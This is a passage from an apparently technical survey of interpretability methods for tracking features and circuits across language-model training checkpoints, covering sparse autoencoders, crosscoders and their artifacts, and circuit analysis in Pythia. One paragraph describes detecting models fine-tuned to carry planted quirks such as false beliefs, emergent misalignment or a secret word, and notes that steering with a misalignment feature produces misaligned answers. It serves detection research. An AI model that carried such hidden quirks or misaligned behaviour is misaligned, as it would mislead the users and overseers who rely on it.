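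A layer exchange in *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) seems at first to contradict the early location Laubrock found. Zhou measured how far each layer's provisional prediction was from the model's final one, and found that instruction-tuned models settle on their next token in later layers than base models do. Zhou then swapped feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, between the two versions. Putting late instruction-tuned blocks into base models increased the distance in the last fifth of the network by 0.34 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions). Early and middle blocks reduced it by 0.03 and 0.05 nats, and random disturbances of matching size in late layers changed it by only 0.003 nats.

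The two findings are compatible because Laubrock measured which answer the model preferred, while Zhou measured when it settled on one. Zhou's measure also covers layers inside the late group being exchanged, which gives that group an advantage over the others. The late blocks affect behavior in at least one case. When Zhou put the base model's late blocks into instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a blind judge comparing replies to assistant-style prompts preferred the unmodified model's in 94.7% of comparisons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test, however, fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%.

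## How are sparse-autoencoder features matched from one checkpoint to the next?

Exchanging layers or activations helps locate a difference between two checkpoints, but it doesn't show which concepts changed. Probes and steering directions can follow a concept if researchers choose it in advance and have examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of features from the activations alone, so researchers don't have to choose concepts in advance. They can then try to follow each feature through training.

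For an activation *x*, the SAE's encoder computes how strongly each feature *i* is present:

*fᵢ*(*x*) = max(0, *eᵢ*·(*x* − *b*) + *aᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the direction the encoder uses to detect the feature, and *b* and *aᵢ* are learned offsets. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' own directions *dᵢ*, each of length 1, in those amounts:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*

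Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*(*x*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so that most of the *fᵢ* are zero for any given token. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

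An SAE's output is a sum of its features, so shuffling them leaves the output unchanged, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Feature 12 in an SAE trained at step 1,000 has no particular connection with feature 12 in one trained separately at step 10,000. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by training a single dictionary on all checkpoints at once. Two other methods for connecting features use a separate SAE for each checkpoint.

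### Starting each SAE from its neighbor

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a method called SAE-Track, which initializes each checkpoint's SAE with the trained SAE from the previous checkpoint. In their example run on Pythia-410M, they trained the first SAE on the untrained network's activations for 300 million tokens, and each later SAE on activations for only 5 to 15 million. If the model has changed little between checkpoints, each feature should need only a small adjustment and can keep the same index. However, their mathematical argument for this covers single training steps, and the later checkpoints in the run are 5,000 steps apart.

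The features developed in three phases. In the untrained network, some fired on a single token, such as "century", and others looked like noise. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed in the second phase, which the study illustrates with checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 11,000. In the last phase, both the single-token and the concept features settled. Xu and colleagues found similar phases in two other sizes of Pythia and two GPT-2 models.

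A feature could keep the same index number across checkpoints but change in meaning. Some features kept responding to the same token, some shifted to a different token or concept, and some noisy ones became meaningful. One feature fired on both senses of "firm" at first, but by the end its strongest activations were all on the company sense.

To measure how gradually features formed, Xu and colleagues took the contexts that activated each feature most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then computed how similar the model's activations for those contexts had been at an earlier checkpoint *t*:

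*M*(*t*) = average similarity among the feature's contexts − average similarity among random contexts

For token features, *M* was high from the start, as expected if even an untrained network gives similar activations to a repeated token. For concept features, it rose gradually. Part of that rise is due to the method, which uses contexts chosen because they activate the same feature at the end of training. *M* can also fall without any loss of features. Early in the training of GPT-2 small, nearly all activations pointed in the same direction, so both averages were close to 1 and *M* fell to almost zero.

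Most features' decoder directions turned considerably during training, and many kept moving after the feature's meaning had stopped changing. This finding is more credible because inheriting weights should make directions look more stable than they are, although some of the movement could come from the SAE's own continued training. The pattern resembles coordinate drift, but Xu and colleagues didn't align the activation spaces first, so it is unclear how much of the movement a single rotation would explain.

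### Pairing separately trained SAEs

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead trained a fresh SAE at each of seven checkpoints, for four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They ran the SAEs on the same 20,000 tokens and computed the correlation *r* between the activations of each old feature and each new one. Two features correlate strongly if they fire on the same tokens, whatever their directions, so a rotation of the activation space wouldn't prevent a match.

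The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose the old SAE has features A, B and C, and the new one has X, Y and Z:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Features A and B from one checkpoint both correlate best with feature X from the next. Pairing A with X leaves B with Y, for a total correlation of 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 1.65, where 0.45 is the third pair's correlation. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.45 = 2.10, the highest of the six possible totals.

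Stecher and colleagues accept a pair only if *r* is at least 0.5. By that rule, A and B survive, C counts as a death, and Z counts as a birth. With a threshold of 0.4, C would have been matched to Z, and the same activations would show no births or deaths.

Their counts of births and deaths, in thousands, were:

| Steps | Births, 160M | Deaths, 160M | Births, 410M | Deaths, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
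| 0 to 1,000 | 1,288 | 225 | 1,414 | 306 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 154 | 77 | 287 | 115 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 91 | 366 | 82 | 136 |

Each birth or death counts once for every token on which the feature fires, so broad features weigh more than narrow ones.

Stecher and colleagues conclude that features appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Unequal intervals between checkpoints exaggerate this ratio. The second interval is nine times as long as the first, so if every comparison wrongly identified the same number of features as new, the rate per step would still fall ninefold. But the counts also fell, by a factor of about 8 in the smaller model and 5 in the larger, so interval length can't explain the whole decline.

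Features that fired broadly were much more likely to survive than those that fired narrowly. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 had an unbroken chain of matches to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. The figures for Pythia-410M were 38% and 0.4%. About 50 features in each model were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, and most of them had appeared by step 1,000.

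Removing the 51 persistent features of Pythia-160M together raised its prediction error by 0.90 nats, while removing similar features that hadn't persisted raised it by 0.57, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats. In the smaller model, nearly all of the effect came from 19 features that respond largely to character fragments and encoding errors. Removing the other 32, which included more recognizable features such as discourse markers, raised the error by only 0.001 nats.

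By step 1,000, the persistent features' firing patterns were nearly final, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. This agrees with SAE-Track, though the matching rule makes this result more likely because it selects features whose firing patterns persist, regardless of their directions.

### Turnover that comes from the random seed

Two SAEs can learn different features from one unchanged model. Paulo and Belrose trained two on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and the figure fell to 30% in Llama 3 8B with a larger dictionary. If the two Pythia SAEs had come from different checkpoints,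 this rule would have made it look as if training had replaced more than half of the features.

Some features are much easier to find again than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features fired less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

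This could also explain the survival figures. A feature present at step 1,000 must be matched five times in a row to reach the end. If broad features had an 84% chance of being matched each time and narrow ones had a 36% chance, about 42% of the broad features and 0.6% of the narrow ones would survive. Differences between SAEs might produce match rates like these even if the model never changed.

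The number of features that match also depends on how much data the SAEs were trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Under Paulo and Belrose's rule, one type of SAE matched only 2% of its features after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although it already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAE. These figures may be too high for independently initialized SAEs. In two of the study's three example pairs, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs shared their starting weights. The SAEs in the life-history study were trained on even less data, at most about 256,000 activations each, although that study's looser matching rule should find more matches.

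More data doesn't remove the problem entirely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. On a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply. Feature births between step 0 and step 1,000 are especially hard to interpret, because many features from an untrained network wouldn't have a match in a second SAE trained on that same network.

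Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis from independent starting weights, with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, and also tried SAEs trained on more data. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, and at least 70% of these features were broad early on in every case. The counts are reproducible, but similar counts can come from different features. The replication also doesn't measure how many features would appear to die between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint.

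### Inherited labels, splits and false deaths

Starting an autoencoder from the weights of a neighboring checkpoint's autoencoder has the opposite weakness. Suppose a feature for apologies disappears from the model while one for refusals forms along a nearby direction. Further training of the autoencoder may move the apology entry in its dictionary onto the refusal feature, so the two features will look like one that changed its meaning.

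Xu and colleagues tested their method by running it backward through the checkpoints from the final SAE. The overall curves looked much the same, so the three phases don't seem to depend on the direction of tracking. But the backward run also passes weights from one SAE to the next, so it could carry labels across the same changes.

Matching features between separately trained SAEs is difficult when features split. Suppose an old feature is fully on for 5% of tokens and off otherwise, and two new features split those tokens equally. Each new feature has a correlation of about 0.70 with the old one, so the matching records one survivor and one birth. If four new features split the tokens equally instead, the correlations drop to 0.49, and the matching records one death and four births. Four features that merge into one would produce four deaths and one birth. The matching can record these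 births and deaths even if the model's activations contain the same information throughout.

A feature can also seem to die because the SAE no longer describes the activations well. In layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's overall error kept falling. This drop explains the unusually high number of late deaths in the table. The layer's activations had become concentrated in a few dimensions, and by the end of training, replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing it with the average output. Training the SAE on ten times as much data barely changed the number of active features.

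The number of dead features varies widely between models for similar reasons. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with identical SAEs, almost no features are dead on GPT-2 and 72% are dead on the protein model AlphaFold3. It attributes many of the dead features to activation dimensions whose average is large compared with their variation.

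Using one dictionary for every checkpoint avoids the numbering problem, but the dictionary fits other checkpoints badly if feature directions have moved. This may have happened when Sawmya and colleagues applied an SAE trained on the final checkpoint to early ones. Stecher and colleagues tested the reverse mismatch by putting the persistent features' step-1,000 directions into Pythia-160M's final dictionary. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing those features did.

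### Measuring the turnover of an unchanged model

The most important control is to train two SAEs on the same checkpoint and match their features by the same rule used across checkpoints. Suppose SAEs from steps 10,000 and 40,000 match on 63% of their features. If two SAEs from step 10,000 match on 90%, the model probably changed a good deal, but if they match on 65%, nearly all of the apparent turnover comes from the SAEs. Researchers need this baseline at both checkpoints, and separately for broad and narrow features, because the match rate can vary with the checkpoint and with how broad the features are.

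Giving every SAE the same starting weights can raise the match rate for reasons unrelated to the model, so it is no substitute. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection, had used the same seed, which probably helped an earlier study match features between layers. Using a more stable type of SAE does help. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of features were stable in SAEs trained with the penalty described above, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs at similar sparsity, but the SAEs with the penalty explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%).

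For SAE-Track, the equivalent control is to keep training an SAE on the same checkpoint for the usual number of tokens and see how far its features move. Researchers could also match the features of the tracked SAE at the final checkpoint to those of an SAE trained from scratch on that checkpoint. Xu and colleagues found that the two had similar reconstruction error and sparsity, but Ghosh and colleagues' results show that SAEs similar in these ways can still have quite different features.

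Matched features should also be tested for whether they affect the model's output in the same way. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features between SAEs trained from different seeds on the same layer of an image model. For each pair, Li removed the two features separately and compared how the model's output changed. The changes agreed closely for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and for none when the partners were shuffled. Matching one feature to several fixed few of the failures, so features splitting into several wasn't the main cause.

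Li could predict nearly all of these outcomes from what the two features add at the layer itself:

error = 1 + *s*² − 2*scρ*

Here *s* is the ratio of the features' overall strengths, *c* is the cosine between their directions, and *ρ* is the cosine between their activations across tokens. An error above 0.25 predicts that the effects will differ. With equal strengths and *c* = *ρ* = 0.9, the error is 0.38. With *ρ* = 0.5, it is at least 0.75 even if the directions are identical. For sparse features *ρ* is close to the correlation *r*, so a pair that barely passes the life-history threshold may well have different effects. To apply this test between checkpoints, researchers would first have to align the activation spaces, because coordinate drift alone would lower *c*.

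## What do crosscoders add, and which changes do they invent?

Matching features across separately trained SAEs can make differences between the SAEs look like changes in the model. A crosscoder avoids this matching because it is a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once, so each feature has the same index at every checkpoint. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design in 2024 to compare layers and models, and other researchers have since used it to compare training checkpoints.

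All the checkpoints read the same text. For each token, let *x*(*c*) be the activation at checkpoint *c*. The encoder adds up evidence from every checkpoint to compute one strength per feature:

*fᵢ* = max(0, Σ *eᵢ*(*c*)·*x*(*c*) + *aᵢ*)

Here the sum runs over checkpoints. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared strengths:

*x̂*(*c*) = *b*(*c*) + Σ *fᵢ* *dᵢ*(*c*)

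Training minimizes the reconstruction error over all checkpoints plus a sparsity penalty:

Σ ‖*x*(*c*) − *x̂*(*c*)‖² + *λ* Σ Σ *fᵢ* ‖*dᵢ*(*c*)‖

The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of the decoder vector. Otherwise the crosscoder could lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector.

Every decoder vector in the SAEs described earlier had length 1, but a crosscoder's decoder vectors can vary in length. If a feature helps rebuild activations at step 10,000 but not at step 100, the penalty should push its step-100 decoder toward zero. Researchers therefore read changes in the length ‖*dᵢ*(*c*)‖ over training as the feature's rise and fall, and the angle between its decoders at two checkpoints as its rotation. A common summary for a pair of checkpoints is the relative decoder norm, ‖*dᵢ*(new)‖ / (‖*dᵢ*(old)‖ + ‖*dᵢ*(new)‖),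 which is 0 for a feature found only at the old checkpoint, 1 for one found only at the new checkpoint, and 0.5 for one equally strong at both.

### Features across 32 checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. The crosscoders reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint.

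Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent, began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times.

To check that decoder length measures a feature's presence, researchers trained a linear probe at each checkpoint to predict from its activations whether the feature was active. Probe error and decoder length had an average correlation of −0.87, so features tended to be easier to predict at checkpoints where their decoders were longer.

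Most emergent features lasted once they had formed, with decoders longer than 0.3 at over 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from that step or later. In Stecher and colleagues' separately trained SAEs, by contrast, fewer than half of even the broadest features at step 1,000 survived to the end. This gap comes partly from the methods, because differences between SAEs make features seem to turn over more, and a crosscoder makes them seem more continuous by using the same feature strengths at every checkpoint.

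Feature directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. They then turned more slowly, and the final directions were still noticeably similar to those just after the sharp turn. The measurement may overstate that turn because it covers emergent features, whose decoders were close to zero before step 1,000, and the direction of a near-zero vector can be mostly noise. As with SAE-Track, the directions weren't aligned before being compared, so a rotation of the whole space might explain part of the turning.

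Features that peaked later also tended to be more complex. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of peak strength, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of their variation. The order is clearer for features that Ge and colleagues identified by fixed rules in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the preceding token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that detect a repeated sequence, and can help continue it, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

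The training loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few emergent features exist. Ge and colleagues propose that the model is learning simple word statistics in this period. Its predictions quickly came to match how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another, and its loss approached the lowest value possible from these statistics alone. Ge and colleagues call this period the statistical learning phase and the rest of training the feature learning phase.

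They also measured how much of the activation space each feature has to itself:

*Dᵢ* = ‖*dᵢ*‖² / Σ (*d̂ᵢ*·*dⱼ*)²

Here *d̂ᵢ* is *dᵢ* scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features *j*. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1, while two features of equal length that point the same way score ½ each. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, as if the original features were squeezed together to make room for new ones. This fits the two-phase account, but a crosscoder looks only for sparse features, so it could miss early structure that is spread across most tokens.

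### Which features matter for a task

Decoder length doesn't show whether the model uses a feature. Ge and colleagues estimated this with attribution scores on pairs of prompts, such as "The teachers near the desk" and a version with the singular "teacher". If *m* is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, a feature's score is

[*fᵢ*(original) − *fᵢ*(altered)] · ∂*m*/∂*fᵢ*

The derivative estimates how strongly *m* responds to the feature at that checkpoint, and they averaged it over ten points between the two prompts.

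In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns became important first, followed by features that mark the phrase between subject and verb. Removing a few dozen top features badly damaged performance at each checkpoint, and keeping only the top features largely preserved it. On the task with Mary and John, however, the top features alone couldn't restore performance.

Three features were in turn the largest contributor to verb agreement, which Ge and colleagues interpret as evolution of the circuit. It could also be an artifact of the crosscoder, which sometimes splits one concept into several features that are active at different times. Two of the three features respond to nearly the same thing, the end of the phrase after the subject. In another example, three features for long repeated passages were active in periods that didn't overlap. After step 2,000, almost exactly one feature for this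 concept was active at each checkpoint, but the total number of such features grew with the size of the dictionary, so more features appear and disappear across the same checkpoints when the dictionary is larger. Ge and colleagues found such splitting rare and mostly limited to features that are active often. They suggest that the concept's activation pattern does change slightly over training.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared only two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen where grammatical accuracy or the activations changed sharply. They studied 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. For each feature they estimated an indirect effect at checkpoint *c*:

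IE(*i*, *c*) = *m*(feature set to zero) − *m*(unchanged)

In this study, *m* is the log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the right one, so a positive effect means that the feature helps. The relative indirect effect is a feature's share of importance at each checkpoint:

RelIE(*i*, *c*) = |IE(*i*, *c*)| / Σ |IE(*i*, *c′*)|

The sum covers the checkpoints being compared. These are some of the features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B:

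| Feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the important features mostly detected particular words or word pieces, while later ones responded to grammatical categories. Accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable, but features kept gaining and losing importance until the end. In BLOOM, features shared across languages replaced several single-language features. By the end, one feature detected relative pronouns in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones responded to punctuation.

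Bayazit and colleagues report that, in their ablations, they found more meaningful task features with RelIE than with the relative decoder norm. But the indirect effects are estimated from gradients, and the feature descriptions depend on human judgment. RelIE also ignores the sign of an effect. A feature with an effect of −0.2 at one checkpoint and +0.2 at another would score 0.5 at both and seem equally important. Dahiya and Blondin found this kind of reversal for the repeated name. Signed effects, which Bayazit and colleagues also plot for some features, would show the reversal.

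### A crosscoder fitted to weights

The unembedding matrix is the last set of weights in the network. It has one row per token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of a token's row *w* with the final activation *h* is that token's logit. Between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

Δ*h*·*w* + *h*·Δ*w* + Δ*h*·Δ*w*

A better answer can therefore come from better activations, a better unembedding matrix, or both. He et al. tracked the matrix by fitting a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. This method covers the whole vocabulary and requires only the saved weights, without running any text through the models.

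In Pythia, the matrix reorganized most between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The peak was greater than expected by chance in all three models, and 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries gave the same window. In OLMo-2-7B, reorganization peaked between 1% and 3% of the way through the main pretraining phase, but the peak wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). The Pythia window includes the turning point that Ge and colleagues found in middle-layer activations, so much of the network may reorganize at that time.

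The unembedding matrix lagged behind the activations. At step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a probe could classify subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was at chance. Using the matrix from another intermediate checkpoint didn't help on this task, but on ordinary text in Pythia-1B, the step-1,000 matrix lowered the prediction error of step-256 activations by 1.50 nats.

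He and colleagues also trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the unembedding matrix learned. Faster learning made the matrix's features peak earlier and closed the gap between probe and output sooner, while the final losses stayed within 0.06 nats of one another. This is good evidence that, early in training, when a behavior appears can depend on the last layer. The matrix's learning speed probably explains little of the long lag Xun found, because Pythia-12B's output was still catching up at step 32,000, well after the matrix had reorganized.

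The feature histories were less stable than the timing of the reorganization. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then faded. When He and colleagues refitted the crosscoder without the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%. A feature's history can therefore depend on which checkpoints the researchers include.

### How the sparsity penalty creates false births

The penalty can also make a feature seem to appear from nowhere. Suppose that only one feature is active on some tokens, and that it adds a vector of length *s* to the activation at a given checkpoint. For each checkpoint, the crosscoder then chooses a contribution *t* = *f*‖*d*‖ that minimizes (*s* − *t*)² + *λt*. The best choice is *t* = *s* − *λ*/2, or zero if *s* is smaller than *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.3, a feature that grows steadily over four checkpoints looks like this:

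| | Checkpoint A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fitted contribution | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

A feature can already exist at checkpoint A even though the crosscoder's decoder vector for it there has length zero, so we would wrongly conclude that it first appeared at checkpoint B. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this complete shrinkage in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

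They also describe latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents a shared concept with different features for different models. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 at both an old and a new checkpoint. One shared feature incurs a penalty of *λ*(1 + 1). Two separate features, one for each checkpoint, incur *λ* + *λ*. The reconstruction is equally good either way, so both solutions have the same loss. If training produces the separate features, one feature seems to disappear and another to appear, although the concept never changed.

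Minder and colleagues looked for both problems in crosscoders that compare the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. Their test, latent scaling, takes a feature that looks specific to the chat model and finds how much of its contribution is present in the base model's activations *h*(base). It chooses the number *β*(base) that minimizes

Σ ‖*β* *f* *d*(chat) − *h*(base)‖²

over many tokens. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives *β*(chat). The ratio *β*(base)/*β*(chat) is near 0 for a feature that is truly specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. If checkpoints A and D in the example were the base and chat models, the ratio would be 0.1, the true ratio of their contributions.

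To identify the cause, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on two parts of each activation: the crosscoder's reconstruction and the error left over. If the missing feature shows up in the error, its decoder has shrunk. If it shows up in the reconstruction, other features represent it.

With the L1 penalty above, most of the 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat model failed these checks. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features across a batch of inputs. This limit doesn't depend on decoder length, so it doesn't push weak decoders to zero. It also favors representing a concept that both models share as a single feature, because splitting the concept into one feature per model would take up two of the limited active slots. Most of the chat-specific features in this crosscoder passed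 the checks, including features for several kinds of refusal and one that is active when the user states something false.

A causal test led to the same conclusion about decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how far the predictions were from the intact chat model's. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features ranked most chat-specific by decoder length closed 50% of the gap early in the response, and the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the ranking was uninformative. The BatchTopK crosscoder still missed a lot. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations it failed to reconstruct explained the behavior at least as well as all its features did.

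These problems affect how far the checkpoint studies can be trusted. The loss that Bayazit and colleagues give for their crosscoders includes the L1 penalty, and RelIE doesn't avoid the artifacts this penalty causes. Indirect effects pass through the decoder, so a feature whose decoder has shrunk to zero also has an estimated effect of zero. The feature for "man" is important at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but not at 4 billion. This may be decoupling, where another feature represented the word at the middle checkpoint. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong contributions but acts almost like L1 on weak ones, so they may still date feature births somewhat late.

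To use latent scaling across pretraining, researchers would first have to align the models' activation spaces. The method measures a feature along its direction in one model, so if that direction has turned by 90 degrees in the other, the ratio will be near zero even though the information remains.

### Small changes that a crosscoder misses

A crosscoder can also miss a real change. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may change activations only slightly and on few tokens, so leaving the change out adds little to the reconstruction error. The crosscoder then uses its limited number of active features for common concepts that both models share.

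Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by also training the crosscoder to predict the difference Δ between the two models' activations. The additional loss is

‖Δ − Σ *fᵢ* (*dᵢ*(new) − *dᵢ*(old))‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of features that they set aside for differences, so the shared features can't account for the change. To make differences more visible, they had each model answer 100,000 prompts and then ran both models on all the answers.

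In tests on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief, emergent misalignment or a secret word, the method found a feature that could steer the relevant behavior in all ten, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder. Steering had weak effects on a model that had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences, except when the prompt asked about favorite animals.

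A method designed to find differences might report differences that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a model. The features set aside for differences all had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models have identical activations, so Δ is zero on every token. Comparing a model with a copy trained briefly on neutral text would be a harder test. In long pretraining runs, coordinate drift would make Δ large everywhere, and the method might then represent the drift as new features.

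Features specific to the fine-tuned model aren't necessarily new, either. Like Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction, the misalignment feature has a counterpart in the original model. Steering the original model with this feature produced misaligned answers, which it normally doesn't give. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations.

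### What a shared index establishes

A shared feature index means that one pattern of activity across tokens helped reconstruct the activations of several checkpoints. It doesn't show that each checkpoint computed that pattern, because the encoder combines activations from all of them. Suppose a late checkpoint represents sarcasm, but an early one represents only the words. The late checkpoint's activations can turn the feature on for sarcastic sentences. If those sentences share some vocabulary, the early checkpoint's decoder will learn a vector for that vocabulary, and the sarcasm feature will seem to have existed from the start.

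Ge and colleagues' probes offer only partial protection, because a probe could also use vocabulary to predict when the feature is active. A stricter check would compute the feature's strength from each checkpoint's activations separately and compare the results for sarcastic and sincere sentences that use the same words.

Ge and colleagues also argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to merge unrelated features, because they have different patterns of activity and merging them would make the reconstruction worse. This argument doesn't apply to two mechanisms that are active on the same tokens. A feature can also keep the same index across checkpoints even if a different component writes it or later layers use it differently, just as a map between checkpoints can succeed despite these changes.

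Interventions can test how a feature affects later layers. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) describes a method that keeps a sparse selection of components at each checkpoint, feeds the reconstruction back into the model, and checks on held-out data whether the model still produces the target output. With a crosscoder, researchers could add the same feature at two checkpoints, using each checkpoint's decoder and scaling for activation length, and compare how the outputs change. If the effects differ, the readout has probably changed, even though the feature's index is the same.

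## Can a behavior stay the same while the circuit behind it is rebuilt?

Researchers have to find the circuit at each checkpoint to learn whether new components have replaced the ones that produced a feature or a behavior. Many start with the earlier task about Mary and John, where John gives the drink and the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". In a second, corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink and the preference should reverse.

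The method treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and each edge carries one node's output into a later node. To test an edge, researchers run the normal prompt but replace what that edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the preference for "Mary" weakens, the edge matters. Testing every edge this way at every checkpoint would take too long, so Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, estimated all the effects at once from gradients. In its simplest form, the estimate is

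effect ≈ (*h̃* − *h*) · ∂*L*/∂*h*

where *h* and *h̃* are the values under the normal and corrupted prompts and *L* is the loss. They ranked the edges by the size of this effect and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when all other edges carry corrupted values. Researchers call a set that passes such a test faithful, and treat it as the circuit.

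### Heads that come and go in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuits behind four simple tasks across training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160M model, one attention head in layer 4 began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible end year. The main head that promotes the next item in a sequence lost this role late in training, just as a head in the last layer took it on. Performance on both tasks held steady through these changes.

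They then asked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. In the fully trained model, the name task has three steps. Some heads detect which name occurs twice. A second group passes on that name's identity and position. In the last step, "name-mover" heads use this signal to copy the other name to the output, while other heads push down the repeated one. At each checkpoint, the researchers picked out the heads that filled each role and measured how much of each step depended on them:

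share = (effect of disrupting the heads in that role) / (effect of disrupting all heads that could feed the same step)

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed steady through training in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, even as individual heads swapped roles.

This is good evidence that the broad algorithm survived, but it has limits. The researchers chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint, so a steady share shows that heads of the same kind, not necessarily the same heads, still produce much of the behavior. With a share of 50% to 70%, a second mechanism could also grow or shrink unnoticed. The test covers only checkpoints where every type of head had already appeared, so it leaves out the early period when Dahiya and Blondin found the models doing worse than chance. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range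 of algorithms.

### Three measures that can disagree

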